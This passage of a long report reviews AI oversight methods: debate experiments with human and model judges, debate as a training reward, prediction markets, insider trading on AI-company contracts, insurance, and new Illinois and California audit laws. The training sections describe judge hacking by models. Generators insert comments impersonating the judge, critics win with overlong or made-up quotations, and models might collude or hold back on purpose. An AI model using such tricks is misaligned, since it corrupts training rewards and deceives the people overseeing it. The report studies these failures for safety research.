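| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Hidden story, verified quotes | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
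| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Hidden story, verified quotes | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden story, verified quotes | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Covid-19 claims, cited sources | 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | Technical facts, nothing hidden | 41% (debate), 51% (consultancy) | 49% | 58% |
| Liu and colleagues | Hidden detective story, some debates slanted | – | – | 63% or 41%, depending on who spoke first |

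Hidden information explains much of the spread in the last column. In the two studies with verified quotes, a debater could settle an argument by quoting the right passage, and a judge with no opinion about the plot had no reason to resist it. Judges in the Covid-19 and technical studies had to give up something they already believed based on what an AI told them. Carro and colleagues explain their own results similarly, suggesting that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks and less when it has to overturn a belief.

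In 2023, debate had an advantage over consultancy when the debaters were people but not when they were GPT-4, and the difference in debating skill explains why. Skill affects the results for consultancy as well as debate, because consultancy looks safe when the consultant lies clumsily. The next generation of debaters may be more persuasive on both sides, and the human experiments don't show which side will gain more. Khan and colleagues have evidence on this from model judges.

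The measured benefit of debate depends on the baseline. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate beat unaided guessing by 28 points but consultancy by only ten. The advantage over consultancy is similar across the studies, at about ten points for Michael and colleagues' human debaters, Khan and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues, and nine for Carro and colleagues. The GPT-4 debates are the only exception. An opponent therefore seems to protect people from a dishonest adviser by a fairly steady amount, but their final accuracy still depends on how hard the question was for them to begin with. None of these studies compared debate with an adviser who is usually honest, or with a written report that includes test results, though either might be a developer's real alternative.

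Very few of the questions were about safety. One of the hundred technical items concerned the dangers of creating mirror organisms, and some of the Covid-19 claims concerned protection from disease. No judge had to decide whether an AI system was hiding something, whether code had a back door, or whether a model was fit for release. Experimenters could come much closer to these decisions by planting a flaw in a large program, giving the debaters the whole program, and letting the judge see only the lines they quote. The experimenters would still know the answer, and the judges would have to follow technical reasoning as well as recognise a decisive quotation.

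## Experiments with models as judges and with debate as a training reward

Researchers use a language model weaker than the debaters as the judge, because a person can read only a few debates an hour and a training run needs a verdict on every attempt the model makes. Even without training any models, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) made about five million language model calls for *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Researchers treat the judge's disadvantage against the debaters as a stand-in for people's disadvantage against future AI systems.

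Developers may well use models as judges in real training too. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind blog post, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect current models to supply the training reward for the next generation, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (word fragments that models read and write). People would write the rules of the debate and audit the results.

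But a weak model isn't a good substitute for a human judge. It may be able to answer the question correctly without the debate, as many of Carro and colleagues' model judges seemed able to, and then the debate adds little. It has often been trained on much the same data as the debaters, so it may miss the same errors. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that models judge arguments less well than they could because developers tune them mainly to answer questions directly.

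### From pixels to trained debaters

The earliest test used images instead of language. Irving and colleagues showed two players a handwritten digit. Each player claimed a digit, one truthfully and the other falsely, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small image classifier. The players could not fake pixels, and the judge saw only six in total. It chose the honest player's digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% accuracy when the six pixels were random. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%.

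Part of that jump occurred because the judge in the debate had to choose between two digits instead of ten. Irving and colleagues also ran a version in which the judge considered all ten, the liar didn't have to commit to one digit, and any wrong guess counted as a win for the liar. The judge was then right 74.4% of the time with six pixels, a gain of 15 points instead of almost 30. The players found their moves by searching through possible games with full access to the judge, so the test shows what near-perfect players could do rather than what training would produce.

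Kenton and colleagues tested debate with language models on nine tasks, including mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and models such as Gemma 7B and GPT-3.5 judged. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with asking the judge directly, though, it clearly helped only when the debaters could quote a text that the judge couldn't see. On the other tasks, it gave a small advantage or none.

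They also let the advisers choose which answer to defend. A consultant arguing alone persuaded the judge about as often when defending a wrong answer as when defending a right one. When an opponent could reply, the judge became much better at rejecting wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones.

None of these studies rewarded a language model for winning debates. Ansh Radhakrishnan had tried this in 2023 without a significant gain in the judge's accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, succeeded with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on the hidden-story questions from the human experiments. Their judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which they first tuned on human verdicts from earlier debates, partly because the untuned model agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time. They then trained the debater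 to give speeches that raised the judge's confidence in its side. The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the trained debater than with the untrained one, although the reward did not depend on which answers were right.

Training a consultant the same way brought no such gain. The trained debater quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the trained consultant quoted less and repeated itself. The consultant's skill also transferred less well to a different judge, which suggests that it had partly learned the quirks of the judge it was trained against.

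Rebuttal seems to have contributed little here, although Irving and colleagues had counted on it to expose lies. Averaged over the stages of training, the judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant and 77% of the time in debate. When it read two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches, it was right 75% of the time. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from the judge reading both sides. Debates with a single turn, in which nobody could reply, also worked just as well as longer ones.

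### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied what debate adds when the judge can see everything. The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from examples and applies it to a new grid. One copy of a strong model writes a solution, a second copy (the critic) agrees or disagrees and argues its case, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. In the baseline, there is no critic and the model defends its own solution. This is a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy because the model never has to argue for an answer it would reject.

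They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. For each of the two groups,

F1 = 2H / (2H + M + A),

where H is the number of solutions that the judge correctly puts in the group, M is the number it misses, and A is the number it puts there by mistake. If 70 of 100 solutions are right, a judge that approves everything is 70% accurate. But its F1 is 0.82 for right solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

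| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic, in points | Correct verdicts that the judge had checked for itself, without → with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
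| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could from the solution alone. In the other two pairs they were about equally good, so the judge had little to gain from the critic. Those two judges also stopped checking and tended to summarise the critic's objection as evidence, while the successful judges tested it against the problem.

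A judge doesn't have to be able to solve the problem itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, compared with 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but still gained 14 points as a judge. Checking a proposed rule against the examples is presumably much easier than finding it. In all three successful pairs, the rate at which the judge approved wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 points. Elasky and colleagues consider approving a wrong solution the most important error to prevent in training.

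Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from rebuttals. In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who read the whole debate in 94–99% of cases. A single critique may therefore be enough for a one-off check. The size of the benefit also depends on how the judge's prompt is worded. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain fell from 14 points to 7.3.

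Five pairs are too few to establish the explanation. Both conditions failed in the same two pairs, and the three successful pairs were also the most capable, so the effects of the critic's lead, the judge's habits and general ability are hard to separate. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) added a mathematics setting and described the split in terms of a minimum level of capability in the judge. Shah and colleagues credit a similar idea to Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, who suggested in 2019 that debate amplifies a judge's abilities only above some threshold.

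Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring the critic's lead before relying on debate. A developer can measure it for code it can test. For a question like whether a model is hiding something, the developer would need cases where it already knew the answer.

### The Google DeepMind training study

A judge that gives good verdicts may become less reliable once training rewards a model for persuading it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, some of whom worked on the 2024 study, tested this with larger models in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), the paper behind the blog post. They compared debate with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the designers wanted, and in this study it took the form of judge hacking.

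They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, in two roles. The *generator* writes a solution that ends in a final answer, and the *critic* argues against that solution. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads the solution and the critique and decides whether the final answer is right. This judge is *frozen*, meaning training never changes it. It can solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the generator can at the start of training, but the generator soon overtakes it.

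The judge votes eight times on each solution. If r is the share of votes for the generator, then

generator's reward = r

critic's reward = 1 − r.

If the generator wins six of the eight votes, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The two rewards always add up to one, apart from small penalties for breaking the rules on format and length. In the single-player baseline, the judge sees the solution without a critique. Another version rewards the generator for matching the true answer, which shows roughly how well it could do with a perfect judge. Otherwise, Kenton and colleagues used the true answers only to measure the results.

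| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 4 | 74.7% |
| True answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Replacing the judge with true answers raised the peak by 4.7 points. Adding a critic raised it by 2.1, so debate recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

of the gap. Because the gap is small, so is the margin for error. The 95% interval for debate's peak goes down to 73.7%. If that were the true figure and the other two were exact, debate would have recovered only 23%. The interval is probably too narrow as well, since the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

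The trend after the peak matters more than the two-point difference in peak accuracy. In the baseline, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer training a model on tasks without known answers sees only the reward, so they can't tell when accuracy has peaked. The developer would achieve the baseline's 72.6% only if they happened to stop at the right moment, but could come close to debate's 74.7% by letting training run.

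The cause was the judge's declining ability to tell right from wrong. Kenton and colleagues tracked this with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

TP and FN are the numbers of right answers the judge approves and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers it approves and rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge approves 66 of those and 9 of the wrong ones. The generator's average reward is 0.75 and the coefficient is 0.68. If the generator then learns to sound more convincing without solving any more problems, the judge might approve 69 right answers and 27 wrong ones. The average reward would rise to 0.96 while the coefficient fell to 0.20. In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily in the baseline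 but stayed stable for much longer with debate.

Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by the 60% mark. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the generator didn't develop these tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

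Two simpler remedies did worse than the baseline. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, and making the generator write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues also instructed the generator to give wrong answers on purpose. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy rose to about its usual peak with or without a critic. They call this a relatively mild test and leave to future work the study of models that have learned to misbehave.

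### Judge hacking by the critic

The critic can also hack the judge. In early runs without word limits, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards length. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. When the critic always wins, the generator gets no reward for either right or wrong solutions, so it has nothing to learn from.

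Kenton and colleagues restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward when a critique ran over. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar accuracy, but at 150 words the critic used more bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated.

They think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. But a word limit also restrains honest critics. To prove that a large program has a back door, a critic might have to trace a value through several functions, which could take far more than 150 words.

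Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, because the developer keeps only the generator's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who makes the strongest case regardless of guilt. Some critiques exposed gaps in the reasoning, but others quibbled over the wording of the problem. One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because conceding reduced its reward.

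The critic was probably better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than its effect on the judge suggested. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used true answers to train the critic to label solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. When they instead rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have responded too little to the critic, or its votes may have been too noisy. This fits Elasky and colleagues' finding that a better-informed critic helps little if the judge doesn't check its claims.

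Rebuttals made no difference to Elasky and colleagues' judges, but they did help in training when the judge was weak. Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The critic learned to make up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the generator reply made the verdicts more reliable and brought the generator's accuracy nearly up to the level reached with the ordinary judge and no reply. The replies were full of capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. Elasky and colleagues' critics had never trained against a judge, so they may not have learned tricks that a reply could counter.

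It is also unclear how much the critic needs to train. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, a frozen critic gave no benefit over the baseline, which they take as a sign that the two players must learn together. But they also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who imitated training by picking the best of many sampled outputs and found that adding a critic improved accuracy, while optimising the critic improved it little further.

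Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics at around the same time and got a different result. Their generator became more accurate even as their critic learned to win with spurious objections and the judge's verdicts got worse. The generator can improve despite a worse judge because training reinforces whichever attempts at a problem score best. If a judge swayed by spurious objections approves 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, right answers still score higher on average.

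Kenton and colleagues point to several differences in set-up. Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could already solve, and their judge could already grade the problems. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which made it artificially weak. DeepMind used a more capable model and harder problems, and its training adjusted all of the model's parameters. No one has varied these differences one at a time, so we don't know which mattered. DeepMind's strict word limits are another possible explanation, given what happened in its own runs without them.

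### How good the judge has to be

Kenton and colleagues say that judge hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model it grades. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether this gap or the judge's own quality matters more, using small models on school mathematics with no critic. When a model with 0.5 billion parameters trained against a judge with 1.5 billion, the judge's approval rate on unseen problems rose from 68% to 100%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 9%. Against a judge with 7 billion parameters, approval rose only from 47% to 58%, and accuracy ended at its starting level.

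If the gap between judge and model determined how soon the judge gave way, a judge with a bigger lead should resist for at least as long as one with a smaller lead. In one comparison that Wang planned in advance, the judge with the bigger lead gave way 3.5 times sooner. That judge was also less accurate, but 12 combinations of model and judge were too few to distinguish statistically between the gap and the judge's accuracy as explanations. In all but one combination, the judge was at least as large as the model, whereas debate is meant for judges weaker than the model.

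The 7-billion-parameter judge also approved a fluent solution whose only mistake was in the last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41. A critic could have pointed out that error in one sentence, but many safety questions have no single wrong line for a critic to identify.

### From mathematics to safety judgements

A judge can check a disputed calculation by redoing the step. But whether a model's plan is too risky, or its account of its own behaviour is misleading, may depend on values and on facts that nobody can observe. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be much harder to detect in such cases. Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to test prover-estimator debate. In *When Debate Fails*, they report misaligned incentives even on tasks with checkable answers, although they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

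Skill at marking answers right or wrong may not carry over to other kinds of judging either. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared 16 small models as judges. Phi-4 was the best at marking answers when it could see the correct one, but it came ninth at scoring open-ended conversations, where a version of Phi-4 trained for reasoning came first. The study ranked the judges of conversations by comparing their scores with those of two much larger models rather than with people's.

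Known answers also let Kenton and colleagues confirm that the word limits had worked. You can tell from the rewards if a critic wins every debate, but not if it wins half of them with false objections, because the rewards then look the same as an honest critic's. For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest checking the results with a more powerful judge that plays no part in training, though this would catch only the errors that judge can recognise.

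The judge in this study also assessed only the final answer, so a generator could win by reaching the right number through bad reasoning. For a safety judgement, the reasoning often matters as much as the conclusion, because people have to decide whether that reasoning will still hold when the model does something new.

When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the problems, the ability to please the judge carried over to unseen problems better than mathematical skill did. They attribute this to the judge having the same weaknesses on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If they are right, a few tasks with exploitable judges could teach a model a form of judge hacking that it uses everywhere.

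Brown-Cohen and Kenton think debate would improve safety mainly by keeping models from learning bad general lessons when cheating is rewarded. For example, a coding model that earns reward by altering the tests it is supposed to pass might learn more generally that the ends justify the means. Debate could catch the cheating during training, and the judge would never have to decide whether the model as a whole is safe. This seems the most direct way the mathematics results could matter for safety, but the study measured accuracy and the quality of verdicts, not whether the trained models were more honest in other settings.

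The argument also assumes that both players try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge, so they would start debate training before a model becomes misaligned. Buhl and colleagues worried about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately holds back, but the study didn't test for it.

A developer would have a commercial reason to use debate if these results held up on other tasks. Debate needs more training steps and more complicated software, but the developer gets a model that keeps solving problems instead of learning to get high scores from its grader without solving them. Customers would pay for such a model where they can see the difference, but probably not where a rare fault would harm only other people.

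## What working markets and new laws show

Prediction markets have operated for far longer than debate training, so there is more evidence of how they perform outside the laboratory. Their closest use to judging safety has been forecasting whether a published scientific finding will hold up when another team repeats the study. Outsiders must assess a technical claim made by someone who gains from making it, as they must when a developer claims that its model is safe. With a scientific finding, however, repeating the study gives an answer that can settle the bets.

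### Betting on whether studies will replicate

Hanson proposed betting on scientific claims, and several teams have since run such markets. Researchers trade contracts before a replication, and the contracts pay out if it succeeds. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* pools four of these projects, counting any price above 50% as a prediction of success. On that measure the markets were right about 76 of 104 findings (73%), and a survey was right about 68 of 103 (66%). With so few findings, the seven-point gap could easily be due to chance. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), who carried out the pooled analysis, concluded in *Predicting replicability* that both methods can draw out what scientists know.

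Guessing also does fairly well on these questions. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), 151 of 274 retested claims (55%) replicated, so someone who always predicted success would have been right more than half the time. In the earlier example, where 10% of models are dangerous, a "safe" verdict from a method that is right 73% of the time would lower the chance that a model is dangerous to about 4%.

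Simple statistics may do as well as the traders. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* describes prediction markets in which each contract started at a price calculated from the original study's p-value, a measure of how surprising the result would be if there were no real effect. The starting prices classified 76% of the findings correctly, compared with 69% for the prices after trading and 72% for the average survey answer. The margins of error overlap, so trading may not have made the forecasts worse, but there is no sign that it improved them.

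*How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) compares market prices with a measure called predictive power and finds them almost equally accurate, with Brier scores of 0.220 and 0.216 respectively. If 55% of studies replicate, forecasting 55% every time would score about 0.247, so neither method is much more accurate than a constant guess. Market prices also tended to overestimate the chance of replication, though the evidence for this is borderline (p = 0.084).

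These results don't rule out markets for AI safety, because traders in a replication market mostly work from a published paper that anyone can read, while a market on an unreleased model would be valuable mainly for what insiders know. But replication forecasters can learn from a large set of past cases. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) trained automated traders on the outcomes of 402 replication studies. No comparable collection of AI releases with known outcomes exists, and the models keep changing.

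*Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* describes a project that used market prices to choose which studies to replicate. Participants traded on 41 studies, and the team then tried to replicate the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. The prices were therefore informative, but a survey would have led to much the same choices, since its results had a correlation of 0.90 with the prices. The organisers also had no product to sell, so the experiment doesn't show whether a company would delay a launch if market prices favoured doing so.

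*Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reports that markets can predict replication outcomes to some extent, but that running the replication is much more informative. The equivalent for an AI model would be more testing, which a market can encourage only if someone uses the price to decide where to test.

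### Markets inside companies

Employees often know things that their managers don't, and companies have tried to use markets to gather that knowledge. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries. When forecasting weekly sales of each car model, Ford's market had a mean squared error 25% lower than that of the company's experts, which makes its typical error about 13% smaller. A difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two were equally accurate (p = 0.104). Google and Koch had no official forecasts for comparison, but their markets were more accurate than the experts who had divided the possible outcomes into ranges they considered equally likely.

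*Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008) found that employees trading in Google's internal prediction markets were too optimistic about the company, especially when they were new or its share price was rising that day. People who sat within a few feet of each other also tended to make similar trades, so their opinions, like those of the language-model traders described earlier, weren't fully independent. In a market on a launch, the same optimism would make the estimated risk too low.

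One of Google's markets did change what executives did. The company had missed its goal of hiring a particular senior executive for six straight quarters, and traders gave it very little chance of succeeding in the next one. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive joked that he was "shocked and outraged by the lack of brown-nosing", then said that management had looked into the problem and made some hard decisions about what kind of candidate it wanted. The company made the hire that quarter. The forecast was unwelcome, but management already wanted to make the hire, whereas acting on a warning about a model means giving up something the company wants.

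Companies closed these markets even though their forecasts were accurate. Schwarz's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* describes the company's first market, launched in 2005. About 20% of employees bet on it over three years, and it covered more than 60% of the company's quarterly objectives. Google intended to turn it into a public product, but American gambling law prevented this, and the company's lobbying for an exemption stalled after the 2008 financial crisis. The market closed in 2011. When another economist praised the corporate markets for working well, Hanson replied that it depended on what "worked" meant, since the companies had discontinued them.

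Schwarz started Google's second market in 2020, and about 15,000 employees had placed bets by late 2022. He tried to use it to improve the forecasts behind purchases of computers and power for data centres, where an error could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Most managers accepted that the market would be more accurate. But they had little to gain from accuracy, because the company judged them on whether the forecasting process was transparent, accountable and easy to adjust.

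Schwarz had also tried a market on safety at Waymo, the self-driving car company, in about 2019. Engineers disagreed about which projects would most reduce the chance of a collision during certain manoeuvres, so he built a prototype in which they forecast Waymo's own safety metrics. He showed the results to every senior manager who would meet him. One vice-president said the forecasts would help divisions share information about safety, then objected that his own division was trying to restrict that information. No manager backed the project, and Schwarz left.

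The Waymo prototype is the closest documented case to a market on an AI developer's safety work. It produced forecasts but changed nothing, and Schwarz gives no figures on the forecasts' accuracy. Anthropic launched an internal market in 2024 with what an employee called a "focus on decision-makers", but nobody has published evidence that it has affected a safety decision.

### Attempts to move the price

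Experiments give some support to Hanson's view that markets can withstand manipulation. Cowgill and Zitzewitz cite a 2006 laboratory study by Hanson, Ryan Oprea and David Porter in which manipulators did not make prices less accurate. In 2012 Lian Jian and Rahul Sami found that the effect of manipulation depends on how the traders' pieces of information are related. When someone appeared to be manipulating the price in public markets, others bet against them and reduced the effect. A manipulator offers bargains to better-informed traders, which gives other people a reason to become informed.

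In Google's internal prediction market, people who worked on a project, or were friends with someone who did, made about 10% of the trades on it. They were more likely than others to bet on success and made no systematic profit. They may have been overconfident or wanted their projects to look good. Long-serving software engineers at headquarters were less optimistic than other traders and made more money, and their trades helped correct the price.

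Those engineers could see much of the relevant data because Google was unusually open with its staff at the time. Outsiders trading on an unreleased model could not see such data, so they would struggle to tell manipulation from a real fix. The favourable results therefore apply best to a market open to a developer's own technical staff, which is also the kind the developer could most easily shut down.

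### Contracts on AI companies

Real-money exchanges such as Polymarket and Kalshi now offer contracts on AI companies, and insiders appear to trade them. Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reproduces a Wired report that OpenAI fired someone who had "used confidential OpenAI information in connection with external prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee or the trades. Knibbs reported in *OpenAI fired an employee for insider trading on prediction markets like Polymarket* that Unusual Whales, which tracks trading data, had flagged 77 suspected insider trades around OpenAI events.

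According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), 13 newly created accounts staked more than $309,000, an average of nearly $24,000 each, in the hours before OpenAI launched a web browser. The pattern looks suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the traders worked at OpenAI or had been tipped off by someone who did.

Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that the exchanges had courted people with inside information, arguing that their bets serve as a "signal". Hanson makes a similar case for letting insiders trade. The OpenAI case suggests that people will risk their jobs to sell what they know if the market pays enough, but the knowledge in that case was about product launches. The example contracts in Bort (2026), *OpenAI fires employee for using confidential info on prediction markets*, concern what OpenAI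 will announce and when it will sell shares to the public. An employee can know a launch date for certain and collect within days, but an engineer who thinks a model has a 20% chance of causing an incident would usually lose a bet that it will, and might wait a year to find out.

Employers are also trying to stop such trading. OpenAI's policy bars staff from using confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". Roberts (2026), in *Prediction markets have sparked a golden age of insider trading*, describes insider trading on a scale never seen before and suggests that it may soon end. If it does, the price of a safety contract will have to be based mostly on public information.

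Manifold, where people bet play money, has some contracts directly about safety. One user created questions on whether the company that builds the first human-level AI will prioritise corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) and whether doing so will "produce safe results". He was still appealing for traders. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as "safe", so traders might mostly be betting on that person's opinion.

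A contract would be easier to settle if it used a legal definition of an incident, and Illinois now has one. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours. The definition covers deaths and injuries from a loss of control, theft of a model that leads to injury, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. But the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and from 2029 the state will publish only anonymised totals. Traders could bet on the number of incidents across the industry, but the state's figures wouldn't settle a bet on a particular company.

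### Insurance in practice

Some insurers have responded to AI by declining to cover it. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude claims involving generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion leaves the policyholder to pay these claims itself, which gives it some reason to be careful but doesn't reward any particular safeguard.

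Specialist policies come closer to the theory. In 2025 the Financial Times reported on cover that the start-up Armilla sells through insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla first assesses an AI product, and the policy pays for certain losses if the product later performs worse than expected. Such a policy could reward a business for keeping its chatbot reliable, but it is much less relevant to a model that works as expected until someone uses it in an attack.

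Trout's case for insurance depends on premiums falling when a developer becomes safer. There is no public evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic or any other developer of the most capable models has received a lower premium for adding a safeguard or delaying a release. Neither the Illinois act nor California's SB 813 requires developers to buy insurance.

### What Illinois and California require

Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on 6 July 2026 that made Illinois the first American state to require audits of AI developers by independent private inspectors, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which began as SB 315, requires these audits for companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

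From 2028, each of these developers must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, without redactions, though the developer may require it to read them on site and take no notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

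MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay until 2028 leaves time to build the auditing expertise the law will need.

The auditor mainly judges whether the developer has complied with the law and has adequate internal controls. It doesn't decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and it can't stop a launch. The act lists what the framework must cover but lets the developer choose its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The developer can be fined for breaking its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less in it.

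The fines are also small. A first violation costs at most $1 million and each later one at most $3 million. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 17 hours of revenue. In the earlier example, a safeguard cost $0.5 billion, or 500 times the maximum first fine. Only the state attorney general can sue under the act. Publication may matter more than the fine, because a damaging report could drive away a developer's customers or help people suing it under other laws.

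The act's protection of employees may do more for elicitation. A developer may not punish staff responsible for managing safety incidents for telling the state, federal authorities or managers with power to investigate about a substantial danger. It must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to each person who uses it. Engineers can therefore report bad news without trading on it, although the law doesn't reward them for reporting it.

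California's two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, deal with the inspectors instead. The enacted text of *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to work out how it will designate "independent verification organizations", private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Applicants must show their qualifications and explain their methods. Verifiers may charge the companies they assess a market rate, but the payment can't depend on the findings. The agency must also have procedures for suspending a verifier that has conflicts of interest or misrepresents its results.

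No company has to get an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A good audit might therefore help a developer in court, which gives developers some reason to pay for one.

The original bill offered a much bigger reward. A developer would have received immunity from civil claims if a private body approved by the attorney general had certified its model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Pillsbury, a law firm, called this a "certification shield". The immunity would have created strong demand for certificates, but it would also have left developers with less to lose from an accident, and so with a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. California removed this danger when it dropped the immunity, but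 it also removed most of the financial incentive to get certified.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors more generally. From 2029, the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) allows only state-registered auditors to check whether an AI company's internal controls meet California law. These auditors may not audit their own work or have interests that would compromise their independence. Their reports must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access they had, which should make it harder for a company to present a restricted inspection as a full one.

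The rules on changing jobs became weaker as the bill went through the legislature. An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars people from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer may still avoid upsetting it.

The table compares these laws with the regulatory market that Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2019.

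| | Regulatory market | Illinois act | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must a developer hire a private inspector? | Yes | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Does the state approve inspectors? | Yes, by licence | No | Yes, by designation | It registers them |
| Who sets the standard? | Government | Largely the developer | Verifiers propose methods for the agency to review | Industry, where standards exist |
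| What can a careless inspector lose? | Its licence | Nothing specified | Its designation | Its registration |

Illinois creates demand for auditors and California vets them, but neither state does both, and neither sets a safety level that models must reach. All three laws let developers pay for audits but don't let the payment depend on a good result. This removes the crudest form of corruption, though a developer can still choose a different auditor the next year. An auditor on a fixed fee also profits more by doing less work. Bova and colleagues studied "vigilant" payments, which address this by taking money back from regulators that miss unsafe behaviour. California could achieve something similar by removing careless auditors, but only if it could find out what they missed.

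### What stopped developers in 2026

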